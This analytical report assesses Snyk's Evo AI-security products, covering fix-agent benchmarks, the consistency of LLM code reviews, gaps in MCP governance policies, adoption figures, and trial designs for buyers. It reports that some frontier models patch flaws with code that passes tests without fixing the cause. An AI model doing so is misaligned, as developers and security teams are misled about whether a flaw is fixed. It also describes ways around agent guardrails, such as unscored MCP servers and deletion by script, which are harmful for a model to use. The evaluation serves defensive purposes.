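The table converts Snyk's percentages into approximate numbers of fixes.

| Set-up | Mergeable rate | Mergeable fixes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 59.6% | 183 | 124 |
| Claude Code with Snyk's findings | 77.5% | 238 | 69 |
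| Remediation Agent | 90.2% | 277 | 30 |

Giving Claude Code the findings from Snyk's scan added about 55 fixes. Using the Remediation Agent instead added another 39, but those can't all be attributed to its method, because the agent also uses other Snyk data, such as predictions of what an upgrade will break. Snyk's data therefore accounts for at least 55 of the 94 extra fixes. Another company's scan findings might have helped Claude Code just as much.

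Snyk didn't name the model it used, which makes the result harder to reproduce. It also tested the command-line version of the agent, not the hosted campaigns it was announcing, which have a daily limit on fixes and can fetch packages only from public sources. If Snyk's own scanner did the final scans, as it does in the product, any flaw it can't detect would have counted as fixed.

The tests can also miss damage. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes DEPBENCH, a benchmark by researchers at Monash University and Microsoft. It covers upgrades that pass a project's automated checks but change how the program behaves. If the furniture shop has no test for cancelled orders, an upgrade could break cancellations and still count as mergeable. So the share of upgrades that are safe is probably below 90.2%, but VulnBump can't measure how far below.

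Snyk also advertises a 94% improvement in fixing vulnerable packages when it adds its data to a "frontier model". The figure appears to come from an earlier test, described in the May post, in which the data raised the fix rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, from about 23% to 45%. On VulnBump, where Claude Code did much better unaided, the Remediation Agent's improvement was 51%.

Flaws in a customer's own code need a different approach, since there may be no newer version to install. In August, Snyk (2026) reported a test of Claude Opus 4.6 on 143 short code samples, each with one flaw. The model had one attempt per sample, and its fix had to pass two hidden tests, one for the flaw and one for the code's normal function. It fixed 74.6% of the samples alone and 85.4%, or about 15 more samples, when Snyk showed it experts' fixes for the same kind of weakness.

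The hidden tests make this stronger evidence than a rescan, although Snyk chose flaws that a model could fix without seeing any other files. Three models of similar age scored within 2.2 points of each other, which is too little evidence to establish Snyk's conclusion that larger models had stopped improving at this task.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-management company 1Password, got much worse results on harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. Both rarely produced complete fixes. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Routine package upgrades are easier, so the failure rate doesn't apply to the Remediation Agent. The types of failure are still relevant,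 because VulnBump's definition of success also includes passing tests. Pogorelec's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) similarly reports that a patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference.

### Whether a model should judge its own code

Snyk argues that the model that writes code shouldn't also decide whether the code is safe. In the March release, Nair described the division of work as "Claude finds. Snyk confirms." In June, Snyk called its products "the independent validator" of AI-generated code. The argument is plausible because a model that writes a flaw after misunderstanding something may make the same mistake when it reviews the code. Its verdict may also change from one review to the next.

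*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Snyk, 2026) tested how much the verdicts change when a review is repeated with the same code and prompt. Five configurations of Claude models each reviewed ten small JavaScript applications five times, for a total of 250 reviews. Snyk compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code, its scanner for customers' own code.

The models produced 158 distinct findings that matched Snyk Code's, counting each configuration separately, and 134 of them appeared in all five runs. They also produced 161 findings that Snyk Code didn't report. Only 22 of those appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared once. A developer who ran one review would therefore get a partly random list of extra warnings.

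In its August post on code fixes, Snyk wrote that about half of "findings" did not repeat, but didn't mention that this applied only to the unmatched ones. Of all 319 findings, between 25% and 33% appeared only once.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 unmatched findings, 37 of which appeared only once, while Claude Opus 4.6 at the same effort produced five, all of which appeared at least twice. Running the Opus review five times cost about 31 cents per application, so a company could afford to repeat reviews of small programs and look first at the findings that recur.

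Consistent findings can still be wrong. In all 25 reviews of one application, the models reported an SQL injection in a function that printed the database command without running it. In all 25 reviews of another, they reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed, and Snyk accepts that this one is probably real. A scanner that gives the same answer every time will also miss the same flaw every time. Snyk acknowledges that Snyk Code scored 100% in the study only because its own findings were the answer key.

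The study shows that one review by a language model can be unreliable and that a scanner catches some flaws the models miss, which is a good reason to add a separate check. It doesn't test Snyk's main claim, because no model reviewed code it had written. The separate check also doesn't have to come from another company. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes an agent that fixes a flaw and then repeats the original scan before opening a pull request. GitHub provides both the agent and CodeQL, one of the scanners it works with.

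Snyk provides both the Remediation Agent and the scanner that approves its fixes, so the objection that a company shouldn't check the work of its own AI applies to Snyk too. But whether the scanner can catch the mistakes the agent is likely to make matters more than who provides it.

A scan that looks only for the original flaw won't catch a new one introduced by the fix. On 18 June 2026, a code change written partly by GitHub's Copilot Autofix introduced a serious flaw into a public repository belonging to Snowflake, a data company. Anyone could run commands on the machine that handled the repository's automated tasks by opening an issue with a specially written title. Nagli (2026) reported in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* that an AI agent from the security company Wiz found the flaw within five days. Wiz was promoting its own product, and this is a single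 case, but it shows that a second company's tool can catch a flaw introduced by an AI fix. A broader scan by GitHub might also have caught it.

An outside vendor could also have better incentives, since a company that sells a coding model may be reluctant to publicise flaws in the model's code. But a company that sells scanners benefits when customers believe AI-written code is dangerous. To measure the value of independent review, researchers would need to have a model write code, then compare the model's review of that code with reviews by other companies' models and scanners, using flaws that people had confirmed. Snyk plans to add flaws written by language models and an independent answer key to a later version of VulnBench.

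## How well Evo has kept its promises

Analysts welcomed Evo at its launch, but with reservations. In TechSpective, a technology news site, Katie Norton of the research firm IDC said tools like Evo signalled "a meaningful shift in the application security landscape" because they aim to make security autonomous. She also warned that companies would struggle to use such tools until they reached basic AI readiness, since most were still trying to find out where they used AI. Melinda Marks of the research firm Omdia said AI had become the top concern of application and cloud security teams. She thought Evo's orchestration across several vendors could help them set and enforce policies earlier in development. Den Jones, who founded the security company 909Cyber, called the announcement exciting but said the real value would lie in "actual substance, not just marketing momentum".

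Of the three, Snyk quoted only Norton in its own release, using a different comment in which she called Evo a strategic investment and did not mention readiness. All three were judging a plan, because Evo was still an experimental preview.

### What Snyk shipped

The table compares Evo's design at launch with Snyk's later announcements, including two November 2026 blog posts reproduced in *Snyk*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify.

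| Launch capability | Later name | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow Agent | Evo's chat panel is the closest match | Absent from the March, June and August releases |
| Discovery Agent | Discovery Agent, in AI-SPM | Generally available since 23 March |
| AI Risk Registry Agent | Risk Intelligence Agent, in AI-SPM | Generally available since 23 March |
| Policy Agent | Policy Agent, in AI-SPM | Generally available since 23 March |
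| MCP Scan Agent | Agent Scan and MCP Governance, in ADS | ADS generally available from 29 June; MCP Governance by 9 November |
| Red Teaming Agent | Agent Red Teaming, in COS | Generally available since 4 August |
| Threat Modeling Agent | Secure Design Agent | No general release announced in March, June or August |
| Fix Agent | Remediation Agent | In preview at the end of October |
| Reporting Agent | Reports in the Evo interface | No separate agent in the three releases |

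Snyk had promised broader availability in early 2026 and met that date for three of the seven task agents. Two more followed by August. Snyk released the inventory first, which suited the problem Norton had described. Jason Langston, who runs product security at the payments company WEX, said in Snyk's March release that AI-SPM took an afternoon to set up and gave him full visibility. Snyk chose the testimonial, and Langston didn't compare the results with a list made by hand.

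Snyk sometimes made products generally available before they were complete. When it announced ADS in June, it described the product as blocking a coding agent's destructive actions before they ran. But in a guide dated 9 November, Snyk called MCP Governance "the first use case under Govern Agent Behavior" and planned to add controls for agent skills, access to sensitive data, prompt injection and exposed secrets over the rest of the year. A customer who bought ADS in July therefore probably got much less control over agents' behaviour than the announcement implied.

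MCP Governance also has gaps. Its standard policy blocks a coding agent from calling an MCP server only if the server isn't on the company's approved list and has a high or critical risk score (at least 500 out of 1,000). Snyk can't score servers it doesn't recognise, which it says are fewer than 20% of the total. The standard policy would presumably let those through, although a customer can write a stricter one. It also lets through any server that someone has already approved, and Snyk's own example of this has a score of 931.

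At launch, Snyk also promised to deploy agents that would enforce guardrails on running software. Snyk's post of 4 November covers four product lines but doesn't describe any of them as blocking a harmful action by a customer-facing assistant, so the furniture shop's support assistant apparently still lacked that protection.

Snyk has added products that weren't in the launch design. In August, it released Snyk Secrets, which looks for passwords and keys left in code, and automated penetration testing for ordinary applications (Snyk, 2026). Snyk launched Evo to secure AI-native applications, but much of the newer work concerns conventional software or the agents that write it.

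### What became of the orchestrator

Besides answering questions, the chat panel can carry out a security team's plain-language request to add an MCP server to the approved list, according to the November guide. But this is a single action in a single product, whereas the Workflow Agent was supposed to plan a whole job and divide it among several agents. The Remediation Agent's campaigns don't fill that role either, because people still do the planning.

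Snyk has also stopped emphasizing the orchestrator when it describes Evo. In August, Nair called Evo "a connected set of defense loops", and in November Snyk called it a suite of solutions. The change may have been sensible, because a fixed sequence of steps is easier to test than a plan that a language model writes from scratch each time. But Snyk gave no reason for it in these announcements.

Evo works with other companies' coding agents. ADS installs hooks alongside Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and these hooks can stop the agents from calling a blocked MCP server. But neither the hooks nor Evo's own MCP server lets Evo assign work to another vendor's security agent, which was the promise behind Marks's comment. Norton had said that agentic systems would almost certainly need shared frameworks to work together, and TechSpective noted that no candidate had broad industry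 support. The lack of a shared framework may partly explain why Evo can't assign such work, but Snyk attached no such condition to its promise at launch.

### What the adoption figures mean

In September 2026, Snyk reported that Evo accounted for 60% of new deal volume and that its customer count was growing by 81.5% a month. Snyk also said that 76% of customers who bought Evo in the second quarter were using it in production, and reported a total of 417,000 machines.

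The growth rate is the hardest to interpret. If it held for the six months after AI-SPM's general release, the number of customers would have multiplied by 1.815 six times:

1.815⁶ ≈ 36

That could mean growth from 5 customers to about 180, or from 100 to about 3,600. Snyk reported a total of over 4,800 customers in March, June and August. If that total includes Evo's customers, Evo can't have started the period with more than about 134. The growth rate can't last, because two more months of it would more than triple the number of Evo customers.

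The 60% depends on what Snyk means by deal volume, which could be the number of deals or their value. A customer who bought Evo along with several older scanners might count in full. New deals can also be a small part of a company's business. Sacra's *Snyk at $326M ARR growing 7% YoY* estimates that Snyk's recurring revenue grew by only about $21 million in a year, after subtracting the business it lost.

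The production figure is more informative, because companies often buy security software and never finish installing it. But "in production" could mean one team or the whole company. It is also unclear what the machine count includes. Snyk's November guide drew on data from 10,000 developer environments, about one for every 42 machines in the September total. Snyk may have studied a small sample, or the two figures may count different things.

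Even widespread use wouldn't show that Evo prevents breaches. Serious breaches are rare enough that a year without one proves little. A company that has one every five years on average will have none in about four years out of five, even if it doesn't use Evo. Snyk could get better evidence by having some randomly chosen teams start using Evo six months before the others, then comparing how long exploitable flaws stay open in each group. Futurum Group's *Snyk’s Evo COS* suggests watching for a similar measure, independent data on how long critical flaws persist at COS customers.

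Snyk wrote in a post on 4 November that, across its customers as a whole, detections of new critical and high-severity flaws had grown tenfold in a year, and that customers were introducing about eight new flaws for every one they fixed. In May the figure was six, although Snyk may have measured it differently. Most of these customers were probably not using the Remediation Agent, so the figures are better evidence of the size of the problem than of whether Evo works.

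### New leadership and job cuts

Snyk was changing its leadership while it released these products. Peter McKay, chief executive since 2019, decided in February 2026 to step down. According to Globes' *Snyk to lay off 90 employees* (2026), he said the company's next phase needed a leader "with deep roots in product innovation and AI." Ken MacAskill replaced him, on an interim basis according to Simplify. Nair, who had made the public case for Evo, added technology to his title of chief innovation officer between March and June.

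In June, Globes reported that Snyk had told about 90 of its roughly 1,550 employees that it was cutting jobs. On 1 October, Tech.eu's *Snyk laid off over 200 employees, revenues top $300M* (2026) gave a higher total. Both reports probably describe the same round, because Simplify lists 203 job cuts in June and 2025 revenue of $309.2 million, which fit the numbers in Tech.eu's headline. The 90 are therefore likely part of the 203, who would make up about 13% of the workforce.

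Simplify also puts Snyk's 2025 operating loss at $202.7 million. A buyer counting on features still in preview should ask for delivery dates in the contract, since Snyk has to finish them with fewer people.

### Forrester's category and Snyk's rivals

The research firm Forrester has named this market agentic development security. In Forrester's *Why AppSec Needs A New Operating Model*, the term covers end-to-end protection of AI-powered software development, including code analysis, guardrails for coding agents, automated fixes, tests of running applications and checks on MCP servers. Snyk's product of the same name is narrower than the category, which includes nearly all of Evo and many of Snyk's older scanners.

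Forrester wrote that no single vendor yet delivered everything in the category. It also argued that finding flaws was becoming a commodity, and that vendors now had to compete on identifying which flaws matter and producing fixes that developers trust. Stiefel (2026), in *Endor Labs Recognized in the Forrester Agentic Development Security Tools Landscape*, counted 35 vendors in Forrester's survey of the market that spring, including Cycode and his own employer, Endor Labs.

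In its post of 4 November, Snyk announced that Forrester had named it a Leader in the Forrester Wave for the category, a report that scores competing vendors. Snyk received the highest score for strategy and the highest possible marks for several current features, including guardrails for AI coding and AI-driven testing of running applications. This is the best outside endorsement Evo has had, but a strategy score reflects plans as well as finished products. Snyk didn't claim the highest overall score for its current offering, and it probably would have if it had received it.

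Much of the competition comes from companies whose products Snyk's customers already use. Sacra lists as competitors Wiz, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, which have added application security to their cloud security suites, and GitHub, which scans code where developers already store it. Younger specialists are also growing quickly. Aikido sells code scanning and automated penetration testing, and it raised $370 million at a valuation of $4 billion, four times its value ten months earlier.

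AI laboratories have also entered the market. Globes reported that Anthropic's February 2026 update to Claude Code, which added scanning for security flaws, damaged the reputations of Snyk and its rival Checkmarx. A SaasRise article on Simplify's page says Anthropic introduced a free scanner for open-source projects in October. In May, OpenAI announced Daybreak, an application security system. In a post listed on Forrester's *Application Security* page, Jeff Pollard warned that Daybreak would make security more expensive per unit of work, because customers pay for the text its agents process.

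Scanners from AI laboratories make it harder for Snyk to charge for finding ordinary flaws. Snyk has a stronger case when a company uses coding agents from several suppliers, because Snyk can apply one policy to all of them, and a laboratory has less reason to build good controls for its competitors' agents. That advantage depends on how well Snyk's controls work, which a buyer can measure in a trial.

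### Tests a buyer should run

The trial should start with the inventory, since Evo can't assess a component it hasn't found. Engineers who haven't seen Evo's results should list every AI component in a sample of repositories and on one team's machines. The sample should include places where Evo is likely to miss components, such as Java code and settings outside the repository that name models. Comparing the engineers' list with Evo's inventory then gives the share of listed components that Evo also found.

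Suppose the furniture shop's engineers list 90 components and Evo finds 84 genuine ones, including 72 on the engineers' list. Evo's completeness is 72 out of 90, or 80%. If those 84 are 80% of all components, there are about 105 in total. The two lists together contain 102, so both probably missed about three. The number missed may be higher, because components that are hard for Evo to find are often hard for engineers to find too.

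A test of Evo should measure both detection and false alarms, because a scanner can catch every attack by flagging everything. The shop could build 50 malicious MCP servers and skills that do no real damage, mix them with 300 legitimate ones, and run the malicious ones in an isolated environment. The attacks should be spread across tool descriptions, server code, and the results that tools return. The shop should count any malicious server that Evo leaves unscored as missed. It should agree on the test with Snyk first, since Snyk can block accounts for large-scale scanning.

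The two measures are the share of malicious items Evo catches and the share of legitimate ones it flags. A trial of this size gives only rough estimates of both. If Evo catches 40 of the 50 malicious items, its true detection rate for such attacks is probably between 67% and 89%. If it flags none of the 300 legitimate items, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%.

The shop can count wrongly blocked actions by using monitor mode, which records what a policy would block without blocking it. Snyk recommends running it for a week or two before turning on enforcement. The developers whose agents took the actions should decide which ones were legitimate, and the shop can then calculate the number of wrong blocks per 1,000 legitimate actions. A policy that never blocks anything would get a perfect score on this measure, so the shop should also attempt some forbidden actions in a test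 environment and count how many get through. These should include a call to an unscored server and a deletion carried out by a script instead of the agent's usual tool.

To test fixes, the shop should give the Remediation Agent 100 flaws picked at random from its own backlog. *Snyk Sends Its Remediation Agent After the Backlog in Campaigns* recommends judging any vendor's fix agent by VulnBump's definition of a mergeable fix. The shop can go further by using another company's scanner to confirm that each flaw is gone and waiting 30 days to see whether anything breaks.

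The measure is how many of the 100 flaws get a fix that developers merge and don't later have to undo or correct. If the agent proposes 80 fixes, and developers merge 60 but later have to undo or correct five, the result is 55%. A vendor could describe the same trial as a 75% merge rate by leaving out the 20 flaws for which the agent proposed no fix and counting the five faulty fixes. The shop should also record how long developers spend reviewing the fixes, and give the same 100 flaws to the coding agent it already pays for.
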